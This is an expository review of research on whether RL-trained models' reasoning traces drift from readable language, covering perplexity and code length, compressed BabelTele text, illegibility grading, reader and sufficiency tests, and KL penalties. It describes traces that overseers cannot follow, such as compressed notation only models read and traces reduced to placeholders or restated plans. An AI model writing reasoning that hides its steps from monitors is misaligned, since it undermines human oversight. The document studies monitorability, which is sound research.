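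$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 q(w_t\mid x,w_{<t})=T\log_2 \mathrm{PPL}$$

This is the size of the smallest file that could store the trace using the reference model's predictions. The numbers below are invented.

| Trace | Tokens | Bits per token | Total bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 2.3 |
| Shorthand | 50 | 2.4 | 120 | 5.3 |
| Odd text | 50 | 6.0 | 300 | 64 |
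| Full sentences, then a 400-token loop | 500 | 0.26 | 132 | 1.2 |

The shorthand has more than twice the perplexity of the full sentences but the same code length. Packing the same material into half the tokens could fully explain the higher perplexity. Such packing can't explain the 300 bits of the odd text, which must contain something else to which the reference model assigns low probability. This could be a new idea, unfamiliar notation or nonsense.

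Code length measures how predictable the wording is, not how much it means. Choosing between "adding" and "summing" can add a whole bit without changing the argument, while the result of a calculation may add almost nothing because the preceding equation determines it. A trace could also drop an essential step, add nonsense and still total 120 bits. In the loop, 400 useless tokens add only 12 bits. Someone has to check that two traces contain the same steps before treating their equal code length as a sign of shorthand.

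### DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand

In 2026, 1a3orn examined apparent shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning traces on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model mostly wrote complete sentences early in a trace, but later it dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and used forms of "to be" less often. This happened within individual traces, so it is different from a change over the course of training. DeepSeek had trained the model with a length penalty, so it is natural to suspect that the model was inventing a compressed language.

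Yet the model's abbreviations saved no tokens. It shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but its tokenizer uses one token for each full word and two for each abbreviation. "Cat" and "Bird" take one token whether or not the model shortens them. One passage took 92 tokens as the model wrote it and would have taken 89 with the words written out. Writing fewer letters saves effort for a person taking notes, but not for a language model unless it also reduces the number of tokens. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating people's shorthand from its training data.

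The model also used some Chinese, usually where it made sense, such as the word for "at least" in an English sentence. It once wrote a phrase meaning "also don't know" with the wrong final character. The right and wrong characters are both pronounced *dào*, so people typing Chinese phonetically can easily pick the wrong one, and the model most likely learned the mistake from their text.

These examples are good evidence of where the abbreviations and the misspelling came from, but they don't support a general conclusion about the model's shorthand. The difference between 92 and 89 tokens comes from one passage, and a longer passage with more repeated names might give a different result. Dropping "is" and "the" does save tokens, so the length penalty may have encouraged the terse style even if the abbreviations were imitation that served no purpose. 1a3orn found only a few cases like the misspelling.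 A model can also start from human shorthand and change its meaning, as o3 did with ordinary English words.

In a larger test, someone would write out in full the abbreviated passages from several hundred traces, then count the tokens in both versions. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the length penalty would show whether training had made the shorthand more common. Measuring the pretrained model's surprisal would help distinguish imitated human notes, which it should predict fairly well after a few lines, from a newly invented code, which should stay surprising for longer. Neither result would establish that the notes are legible, since people often can't read each other's notes.

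### Text that models can read better than people

Models can use text that people find very hard to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents for another language model and to ignore human readability. The instructions encouraged the models to mix languages, drop grammar and replace words with symbols or emoji. The researchers call the result BabelTele. The method involved no training, and the models compressed the documents before seeing any questions about them.

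On ten long passages, BabelTele's perplexity under eight models was 14 to 22 times that of the original text. The perplexity of ordinary summaries was at most 17.5% higher than the original's. University students answered fewer of the 30 multiple-choice questions correctly when they read BabelTele instead of the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

These figures also show how code length can mislead. Under Llama-3-8B, average perplexity was 9.63 for the original text and 176.60 for BabelTele, or about 3.3 and 7.5 bits per token. BabelTele therefore has a smaller total code length whenever it uses less than about 44% of the original's tokens. In a separate test on long documents, the models removed between 75% and more than 95% of the text. At such rates, BabelTele would have a smaller total code length than the original English despite its much higher perplexity, and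 most people would still struggle to read it. Part of the saving may also come from leaving out details.

Zhu and colleagues report that BabelTele kept 99.5% of the original's "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of its length. They measured fidelity by how accurately a model answered questions, and 99.5% corresponds to the best pairs of writer and reader in a test with 214 questions. The choice of pair made a large difference:

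| Model that compressed | Model that answered | Accuracy from original | Accuracy from BabelTele | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Claude | 94.9% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemini | Gemini | 97.2% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 93.0% | 68.7% | 73.9% |
| Kimi | DeepSeek | 94.4% | 69.6% | 73.8% |

Claude read GPT-5.4's BabelTele almost as well as the original, so BabelTele is evidently not a private code. Kimi's result shows that not every model can recover what it has compressed itself. Some models also had to reason more when reading compressed text. DeepSeek's reasoning grew from an average of 473 tokens with the original passages to 2,493 with Kimi's compressed ones, which reduces the saving from a shorter input.

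The paper's only complete example, a compressed Chinese court judgment, looks less strange on close reading. It uses π for one side, Δ for the other and K for the contract, as American law students have long done in their notes. It also contains real Chinese legal phrases, normal dates, and emoji for a house and money. A Chinese-speaking lawyer could probably follow much of it. Like DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations, BabelTele seems to draw heavily on existing conventions, though it combines more of them than any one reader is likely to know.

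Compression can do more harm when a problem depends on every detail. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested models on questions compressed to several levels. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 82.4% to 72.3% at the first level and 46.9% at the second. Its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions rose from 79.4% to 85.1% at the first level and was 83.2% at the second. A reasoning trace is more like the arithmetic problems, because one missing number or condition can make every later step wrong.

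Neither experiment shows that RLVR would lead a model to write this way. Zhu and colleagues asked for unreadable text, and their models compressed finished documents instead of working through problems. The advantage over readable text can also be small. Using compressed records of past conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 62.5% of questions correctly from BabelTele and 61.1% from ordinary summaries, with nearly the same number of tokens. With the full conversations, it answered 64.8% correctly but used twice as many tokens. If the gain is that small in reasoning too, a reward for correct answers would do little to push a model away from readable English.

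## Testing whether a divergent trace can still be read

A reference model can show that a trace is unusual, but testing whether anyone can follow it requires a reader. Researchers have asked a grader to score readability, asked another model to predict the answer from part of the trace, and removed the odd passages to see whether accuracy falls. The results don't fully agree, partly because these tests measure different things. One of the best-known findings also seems to have come largely from a misconfigured server.

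### What each test measures

Suppose a model has to work out 17 × 6 + 9. The table shows two invented traces, cut off just before the answer, and the expected result of each test. The reader sees the trace but not the question.

| Trace | Grader | Reader | Removing the odd text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 102 lantern lantern, 102 + 9 = | Poor score | Predicts 111 | No effect |
| First multiply, then add the remaining amount | Good score | Can't tell | No odd text to remove |

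Graders mostly judge wording, so "lantern" lowers the score even though the calculation is complete. The reader test measures whether the trace contains enough information to reach the answer. If the reader also had the question, it could answer 111 without using the trace. Removing the odd text shows whether the model that wrote it depends on it, but a model might depend heavily on text that nobody else understands.

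### Grading traces from 14 models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, with the answer choices removed to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, two Qwen models (QwQ and Qwen3-235B) and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's outputs.

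Jose split the traces into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score each one for illegibility, where 1 means clear and higher scores mean harder to read. In R1's trace on a chemistry question, a passage that scored 3 was condensed but easy to follow. A passage that scored 5 mentioned the composer Sibelius in the middle of a sentence about a benzene ring. In one that scored 8, the model reached its answer in the middle of a string of unrelated words. Jose considers text above 5 difficult to monitor.

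Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, but they all returned to normal language for the final answer. DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose thinks reinforcement learning probably caused the illegibility. Traces usually began clearly and became less legible later. Harder questions also produced less legible traces, even after Jose adjusted for length.

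A model grader may exaggerate some of this. One explanation GPT-4o gave for a score of 5 was that the trace's chemical notation might confuse readers who didn't know it. Hard chemistry questions presumably need more notation, which could account for part of the link between difficulty and illegibility. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes the limitations of model graders and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Its author also told Jose that different graders gave inconsistent scores and that some seemed to mark traces down for Chinese words that made sense in context. Having people score a sample of the same traces would show how far to trust the grader.

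### Removing the illegible parts

To find out whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut QwQ's traces at the first chunk that scored 6 or more. QwQ then had to answer immediately from what was left, and the number of incorrect answers rose by 36%. Cutting the traces into 500-character chunks gave similar results. Jose concluded that the illegible parts help the model.

However, this method also removes any clear reasoning after the cut. In the invented example, cutting the trace at the first "lantern" would remove the final addition, so accuracy could fall even though "lantern" does nothing. A commenter on Jose's post raised this objection and suggested having a capable language model delete only the nonsensical words, which the commenter expected would reduce accuracy little. Jose replied that even capable models are bad at identifying which words matter. When asked to explain one such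 passage, a Claude model replied only that it was confused. A word like "watchers" can also look like noise to anyone who hasn't read o3's other traces.

Even a perfect edit would leave a trace unlike anything the model had seen in training, and unfamiliar text can lower accuracy by itself. Caleb Biddulph, who introduced the term "vestigial reasoning" for leftover text that no longer does anything, described a model from earlier work that was trained to assess loan applications. Its performance fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual reasoning. Biddulph thinks the unfamiliar format caused the drop, rather than the loss of reasoning the model needed.

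Commenters therefore proposed removing the illegible words from a model's traces and fine-tuning the model on the edited traces, so that it could get used to their absence. Biddulph also suggested replacing the words with dots, in case the model uses the extra tokens for computation whatever the words mean. One commenter was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for models whose traces are as hard to read as o3's, but never ran the experiment.

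If performance drops only slightly after retraining, developers could remove the text with little loss in performance, which would help oversight. The original model might still have used the text, since it could have learned another way to solve the problems during fine-tuning.

### Illegible traces and correct answers

If models had learned a better language for reasoning, their illegible traces should lead to correct answers more often than their legible ones. Jose tested this by sampling 100 traces per question from QwQ and comparing legibility with correctness within each question. Pooling the questions would have been misleading, because harder questions produce both more illegible traces and more wrong answers.

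The average correlation was only 0.061. Illegible traces did better on some questions and worse on others. In a related test, *What counts as illegible reasoning?* gave complete traces back to QwQ and had it answer from them several times. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

This is decent evidence against QwQ's strange text being a superior way to reason, but it doesn't show that the text is useless. Suppose QwQ can do the same step equally well in normal English or in garbled text. The correlation would be zero, but removing the garbled version would still lower accuracy because it would remove the step. An overseer would have trouble reading the traces where QwQ used the garbled version, although training the model to use English should reduce its accuracy very little.

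### The same model on a different server

Outside researchers often run open models through hosting companies, and a faulty setup can make a working model write nonsense. nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot, suspected that this had happened in Jose's experiment. R1's traces are normally fluent, but on badly configured servers both its traces and its answers sometimes turn into a random-looking mix of words.

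nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated Jose's R1 experiment with the same code on the same 100 questions, with three traces for each. The main change was the host, from Targon to Novita.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
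| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose had earlier recalled that the hosts with legible traces ran a compressed, lower-precision version of R1, but as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies used the same 8-bit precision. Novita's version also answered more questions correctly, which a more damaged copy of the model would be unlikely to do. The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible. Where the average illegibility had been 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's.

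DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host with an official version. In Jose's data, the final answers were legible even after garbled traces, which a simple server fault doesn't explain very well. Still, the same model with nearly the same settings produced no illegible traces on another host, so R1's scores in the original experiment are poor evidence about what reinforcement learning does to language.

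Jose found the repeat convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. In hindsight, Jose would have tested each host's accuracy before relying on its traces. Jose still finds the removal and correlation results interesting, because they come from QwQ, which may be less sensitive to the choice of host, but isn't confident about this.

Jose and nostalgebraist still disagreed in part about what the wrong answers show. Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model more than no reasoning, even if legible reasoning would help it more. nostalgebraist agreed, and claimed only that R1 did no better with illegible text than it could have done with legible text. He also suspected that the illegible text on Targon was no better than stopping early, but didn't test this.

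Server faults affect every measure in this reference. The random words they can produce would have very high surprisal under a frozen reference model, and a researcher could easily mistake them for drift. Running the reference model and the trained model on the same hardware, with the same software and sampling settings, avoids most of the problem. If that isn't possible, the researcher should at least check that the host reproduces the model's published accuracy.

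### Asking a weaker model to finish the reasoning

Reader tests measure whether another model can use a trace, so nobody has to define good wording. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, traces cut off at different points and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The traces, about 84,000 in total, came from 12 open reasoning models working on competition mathematics, GPQA and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Each trace's score is the weaker models' average accuracy across all the cut-off points, so a trace scores well if it helps them early and keeps helping.

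GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 reasoning models, wrote concise traces with little repetition, but they ranked near the bottom for helping weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 ranked third, although their traces were long and repetitive. A person might well prefer the GPT-OSS trace, but a weaker model may need steps that a stronger one leaves out.

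Across the 12 models, accuracy correlated with this score at −0.35. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Length also complicates the comparison, because half of a 5,700-token trace contains much more text than half of a 690-token one. When Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the new ranking still correlated with the original at 0.73.

The test included only problems that all the reasoning models had solved. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the hardest problems, where one would most expect strange language. A low score may therefore reflect skipped steps more often than odd words. The scores helped predict whether weak monitors could check traces on mathematics and logic, but they predicted this less well for questions that depend on facts.

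### Sullivan and Koller's comparison of RLVR and SFT

Sullivan and Koller used a similar test to compare training methods. Their theorems concern how far each method could move a model, and they ran the experiment to see what happened in practice. They trained three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions. They did 30 runs in total, five with RLVR and five with SFT for each model, using different random seeds.

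Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed each partial trace to three small instruction-tuned models. These readers had to predict the answer the trained model went on to give, even if it was wrong. They didn't see the question, so they couldn't solve the problem themselves. To measure mutual legibility, Sullivan and Koller replaced these readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method.

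The table gives the area under the curve for RLVR minus that for SFT, so a negative number means readers found the RLVR traces harder to follow. For the starting accuracy, a problem counts as solved if the untrained model's first or last submitted answer was correct. The matched columns compare checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
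| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility, matched checkpoints | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Mutual legibility, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Mutual legibility, matched checkpoints | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the pattern to how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it then kept going and invented new questions, which often made its last answer wrong. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, and their language changed too. Gemma may have changed less than Llama because it succeeded so rarely that RLVR had little to reinforce.

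The traces they publish are much milder than o3's. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the RLVR-trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" to find how many she has. In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more than Lily. The RLVR-trained Gemma wrote that Lily's total is 50 + 50 = 100 and then added 20, which gives the correct combined total of 120. Most readers could work out what happened in both cases, but someone checking each line would mark several of them wrong.

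Sullivan and Koller also checked whether the models used their traces. The probability of a model's answer generally rose as the model was given more of its trace, except in one group of Gemma SFT checkpoints. When they replaced the trace with one of similar length from a different problem, the probability of the original answer fell sharply for most models.

### How far the reader test supports their conclusion

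The scores for Llama and Gemma remain negative at matched accuracy, so they are not negative simply because less accurate models write traces with more mistakes. But the differences are probably small. If the area calculation uses a spacing of 0.1 between neighbouring cut-offs, Qwen's score of +0.56 would mean an average gap of about 62 percentage points, which is unlikely because the average includes early cut-offs where readers see almost nothing. The calculation more likely uses a spacing of 1, which would make Llama's −0.24 an average gap of less than 3 percentage points, though the gap would be larger at later cut-offs.

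All the readers had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Models this small make arithmetic mistakes and can be confused by unusual phrasing that wouldn't trouble a person or a larger monitor. For example, a small model might try to correct the RLVR-trained Llama's "2 - 25 = 23", while a person would see what it meant. Giving the same partial traces to a stronger model and a few people would show how much of the gap remains.

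SFT on GSM8K's solutions is also a demanding comparison, because people wrote those solutions to be read and the instruction-tuned readers had probably seen many like them. RLVR traces could score lower simply because their style is less familiar. For example, in a problem about selling DVDs, the SFT-trained Llama began with a calculation, while the RLVR-trained version first listed how many customers there were. Listing the facts delays the result but helps a reader who can't see the question, so this difference could raise or lower the score.

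A more informative comparison would use SFT on the starting model's own correct solutions. If the traces after SFT were as hard to read as the RLVR traces, the absence of human examples would explain the gap better than anything specific to reinforcement learning. Collecting enough correct solutions from Llama and Gemma would take a lot of sampling.

The novelty explanation depends on comparing Qwen with two other models, and Qwen differs from them in much more than whether it could already solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller tested only one dataset and plan to add more. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on one task it can nearly do and another it can't.

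The experiment doesn't link divergence to legibility either. Sullivan and Koller used legibility as a stand-in for divergence, although they could have scored the traces under each pretrained model and compared the surprisal with the readers' success. They also always took each model's most probable token, which would have hidden any strange words that the models produce only occasionally.

### Whether a verifier can follow the reasoning

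A trace can contain only ordinary words and still leave out the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this on 40 types of puzzle, including matrix operations, word sorting and geometry. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each type separately with GRPO, using 20,000 examples and rewarding only the answer.

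The "sufficiency" test removed the final answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to follow the trace exactly and add no knowledge of its own. The model did this once with the question and once without it, and the trace passed if both attempts gave the same answer. A second verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, gave almost the same results.

They also measured causal importance, which is closer to faithfulness. They cut the trace at each token and recorded how probable the model's eventual answer was at that point. They then used JS divergence to compare each probability with the one after the full trace. An average divergence near zero means the trace made little difference to the answer.

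Sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks, and causal importance fell on 19. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a separate run on the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and sufficiency rose from 0.23 to 0.42.

In a matrix puzzle, the model's accuracy improved while its trace turned into a general plan that restated the instructions without carrying them out. By the end of training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, a Llama model's whole trace was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

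This is probably because the models didn't need to reason in writing on these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer immediately, without writing a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. If a model doesn't need its trace, even a readable one gives an overseer little evidence of how the model reached its answer.

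The sufficiency test is harsh because the verifier can't see the question, which an overseer normally can. The instruction "reverse each row, then keep the last two columns" is clear to someone looking at the matrix, but a verifier without the matrix can't use it to work out the answer. The test is also lenient because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. Sufficiency also rises with length, so a short trace may fail where a wordier one would pass.

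A little SFT before reinforcement learning raised sufficiency substantially. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain each solution as a teacher would, then used its traces as SFT examples. Without these examples, sufficiency was below 0.1 at the end of training. It reached about 0.5 with 2 or 8 examples and about 0.75 with 512. Final accuracy also rose, from around 30% to as much as 63%.

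This agrees with Sullivan and Koller's finding that SFT on clear solutions produces traces that are easier to follow. The examples seem to matter more than the method, since SFT on reasoning traces apparently also gave o3 its repetitive loops. Yu and colleagues got similar improvements without examples by adding the sufficiency score to the reward. These improvements remained when they removed paraphrases of the question from the trace, so the models weren't just copying the question to help the verifier.

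### Four combinations of divergence and readability

None of these experiments measured divergence and readability on the same traces. The closest is BabelTele, the high-perplexity compressed text that students struggled to understand, but it isn't a reasoning trace. In the table below, only the example in the top-left cell has a measured perplexity. The placement of the other examples is based on judgements about what a reference model would probably predict and what a reader could follow.

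A trace counts as unreadable if a reader can't recover the reasoning from it, even when every word is familiar. An overseer who reads only high-divergence traces would miss unreadable traces with low divergence.

| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Low divergence | Ordinary solutions to competition problems by an RL-trained Qwen model, with perplexities in the lower part of the base model's own range | The matrix puzzle trace from Yu and colleagues, which restates the instructions in plain English and leaves out the steps |
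| High divergence | The solution to the phone problem from the SPAR project, with clear arithmetic between fragments of code and several writing systems | o3's "But vantage illusions parted" in the middle of a chemistry question |

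## Penalising divergence during training

Developers can use a divergence measure to limit drift as well as to detect it, by reducing the model's reward as it moves away from the reference. After this training, a low divergence shows that the penalty worked, but a reader may still learn very little from the traces.

### The KL term and its weight

For one prompt, let $z$ be a whole output, with trace and answer, and $r(z)$ its reward. The usual objective subtracts the KL divergence from the frozen reference $q$:

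$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\,[r(z)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a weight of 0.1 makes one nat of divergence cost as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy. The model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(z)\propto q(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this by grouping outputs by reward. Correct answers become more common, but the mix of wordings among them stays the same. The table assumes a reference model that solves a problem 20% of the time.

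| Weight $\beta$ | Correct answers at the optimum | KL divergence of the whole output (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.607 |

As the weight shrinks, the divergence approaches 1.609 nats, the minimum for a model that is always right, as in *RL's Razor*.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and the approximation depends on how the algorithm applies the penalty. In the token-level form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, the algorithm applies a penalty at each token but usually gives the reward at the end of the output. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, works this way. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that a long trace then accumulates a larger total penalty, which may discourage the model from reasoning at length. GRPO instead adds the $k_3$ estimate of the divergence directly to the training loss.

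GRPO's KL penalty only weakly discourages strange words. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the KL term changes the update for each token by $\beta(q/\pi-1)$, where $q$ and $\pi$ are the token's probabilities under the reference and the trained model. This can't fall below $-\beta$, however improbable the word is under the reference. In the earlier example, the trained model writes an odd word 10% of the time and the reference writes it once in a million. Averaged over the trained model's samples, GRPO's term pushes the word's log-odds down by $0.1\beta$, while the exact gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ would push them down by about $1.05\beta$. The averaged update follows the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ instead, which is less sensitive to strange vocabulary.

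DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the push in this example would be 0.0001. That would still make a useless word rarer over many steps, because the reward's effects on it cancel out on average. But if the word raised the model's success rate by just over 0.1 percentage points, a basic policy-gradient update would favour keeping it.

### Why some developers drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025) removes the KL term, arguing that a model learning to write long traces can move far from its starting point, so the constraint is unnecessary. In RLHF, the penalty also kept the model in the range where a learned reward was reliable, but DAPO replaces the learned reward with an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. Dropping the term also saves computation, since the reference model no longer has to score every sample.

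This argument concerns accuracy, not the readability of the resulting text. Meta also trained its Code World Model without the penalty, and needed a filter to stop the amount of gibberish from growing.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty because it makes training more stable and preserves entropy better than DAPO's other techniques alone. The paper suggests that the case for removing it applies mostly to pretrained models that have had no SFT. Drifting can do more harm to a model that has already learned a good style from examples.

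*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a case where GRPO failed without the penalty. Errors increased during training when only the final outcome earned a reward and successes were rare. The models were trained from scratch, and the penalty, weighted at 0.04, measured divergence from the version of the model that had just generated the training data. The result shows that limiting the size of each update can prevent a collapse, but it has little bearing on whether a frozen reference keeps language readable.

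### Resetting the reference

In long runs, as the model moves away from a fixed reference, the KL term makes up more of the loss and updates become smaller. The survey reports that standard RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps for this reason. *Scaling Up RL* periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimiser, which clears its running record of past updates.

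DeepSeek did something similar with R1-Zero, replacing the reference every 400 steps to balance stability against exploration. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference for a different purpose. Its training method rewards shorter reasoning, and a model that changes too quickly under that reward can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the current reference, and resetting the reference lets it move further over the course of training.

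Resets also weaken the penalty, because each round multiplies the reference probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if every round converges, round $i$ has the same optimum as training against the original reference with a weight of $\beta/i$. In the table above, two rounds at a weight of 1 would give the row for 0.5, and ten rounds would give the row for 0.1.

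In that paper's RLHF experiments, resetting the reference worked better than gradually lowering the penalty's weight, even though both have the same optimum in theory. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model close to the good solutions it found in the previous round.

Resetting the reference model makes the penalty less effective against language drift. The ideal solution would preserve the original mix of wordings among correct traces even after repeated resets, but real training is noisier. If "lantern" rises by chance from one use in a million to one in a hundred, the penalty pulls its frequency back down until the next reset. After that, the reference model also writes "lantern" 1% of the time, so the penalty discourages removing it. R1-Zero's run had about 25 such resets, so its KL term did little to keep the final traces close to the pretrained model's language.

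### DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward

DeepSeek used a more targeted measure against R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. It attributes the mixing to the pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages. When training R1, it added a second reward:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

If the target language is English, a 1,000-word trace with 50 words in Chinese scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this score to the other rewards without scaling it down. Ignoring the layout reward, a wrong answer after a trace entirely in English therefore earns as much as a correct answer after a trace with no English.

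GRPO can also magnify small differences in this score. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy problem are correct, but eight traces are entirely in English and the other eight are 2% Chinese. The attempts differ only in this score, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the English traces have an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1. These are the same advantages as in a group where half the answers are wrong.

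To test the language reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from R1's outputs, with and without the reward. The traces stayed consistent in language when the reward was included but became steadily more mixed when it was not. With the reward, mathematics results were comparable and coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek plots the drop in coding performance but doesn't state its size.

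The published scores for successive versions of R1 show much larger changes, but the language reward doesn't explain them:

| Test | R1-Zero | After SFT on the first examples | After RL with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese school mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
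| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

The fall of 18.9 points on AIME came before DeepSeek introduced the reward, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes it to the small number of SFT examples. Accuracy then rose by 15 points during the stage that used the reward. R1 ended below R1-Zero on two of these tests and above it on the other two, but too much else had changed to tell how much keeping to one language lowered its scores.

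The reward is also a narrow measure of legibility. A trace full of "disclaim" and "marinade" would get full marks because the words are English, while one with a few Chinese words would lose marks even if a bilingual reader could follow it easily. Sullivan and Koller question whether mixing languages is always drift, because bilingual people do it too.

### Sullivan and Koller's three theorems

Sullivan and Koller claim to prove that any limit on drift must lower accuracy, as the language reward seems to do slightly. They define drift as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over prompts, where $P$ is human language and the divergence covers the trace and the answer together. They assume a finite vocabulary and maximum length, and that $P$, the SFT data and every model a run produces give every possible output a nonzero probability.

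The first theorem states that RLVR permits unlimited drift. Sullivan and Koller count any series of checkpoints as an RLVR run if its expected reward never falls. One such series mixes the starting model with a second model that always writes one particular trace followed by the right answer, and gives the second model more weight at each checkpoint. The reward never falls because the second model is always right. As its weight approaches one, the probability of every other trace approaches zero. People still sometimes write those traces, so the divergence grows without limit.

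The second theorem states that drift under SFT can't exceed some finite limit. A run here is any series of checkpoints that never get worse at predicting the SFT data, so the loss can't rise above its starting value. If a model almost ruled out an output in the data, its loss would become very large. The theorem assumes that the data gives some probability to everything people might write, so the model can't come close to ruling out any of it.

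This limit offers less protection than it seems to. The proof multiplies part of it by the largest ratio between an output's probability in human language and its probability in the SFT data. If one trace is a million times rarer in the SFT data than in human language, the limit includes a factor of at least a million. A real SFT dataset is also finite, and most possible traces don't appear in it.

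The third theorem is that for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher expected reward. A perfect model gives wrong answers a probability of zero. Because people sometimes give wrong answers, the perfect model's drift is infinite and exceeds any finite cap. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model under some cap raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed that cap, or the original wouldn't have been the best.

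### A model with one clear style

The proof of the first theorem uses the trace that people are least likely to write, but it would work just as well with a perfectly clear one. A model that always wrote the same textbook solution would also give every other human solution a probability near zero. Suppose people solve a problem in two equally common ways, A and B, and write a certain piece of gibberish once in a billion times:

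| Writer | Solution A | Solution B | Gibberish | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | one in a billion | 0 | 0 |
| Model that nearly always writes A | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | one in a billion | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| Model that nearly always writes gibberish | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 6.21 | 20.7 |

Under Sullivan and Koller's definition, the two models have drifted equally far. Their choice of direction reflects their comparison of drift to forgetting, since a model that never writes solution B has in a sense forgotten part of human language. But an overseer needs to read what the model does write, and the other direction measures that better.

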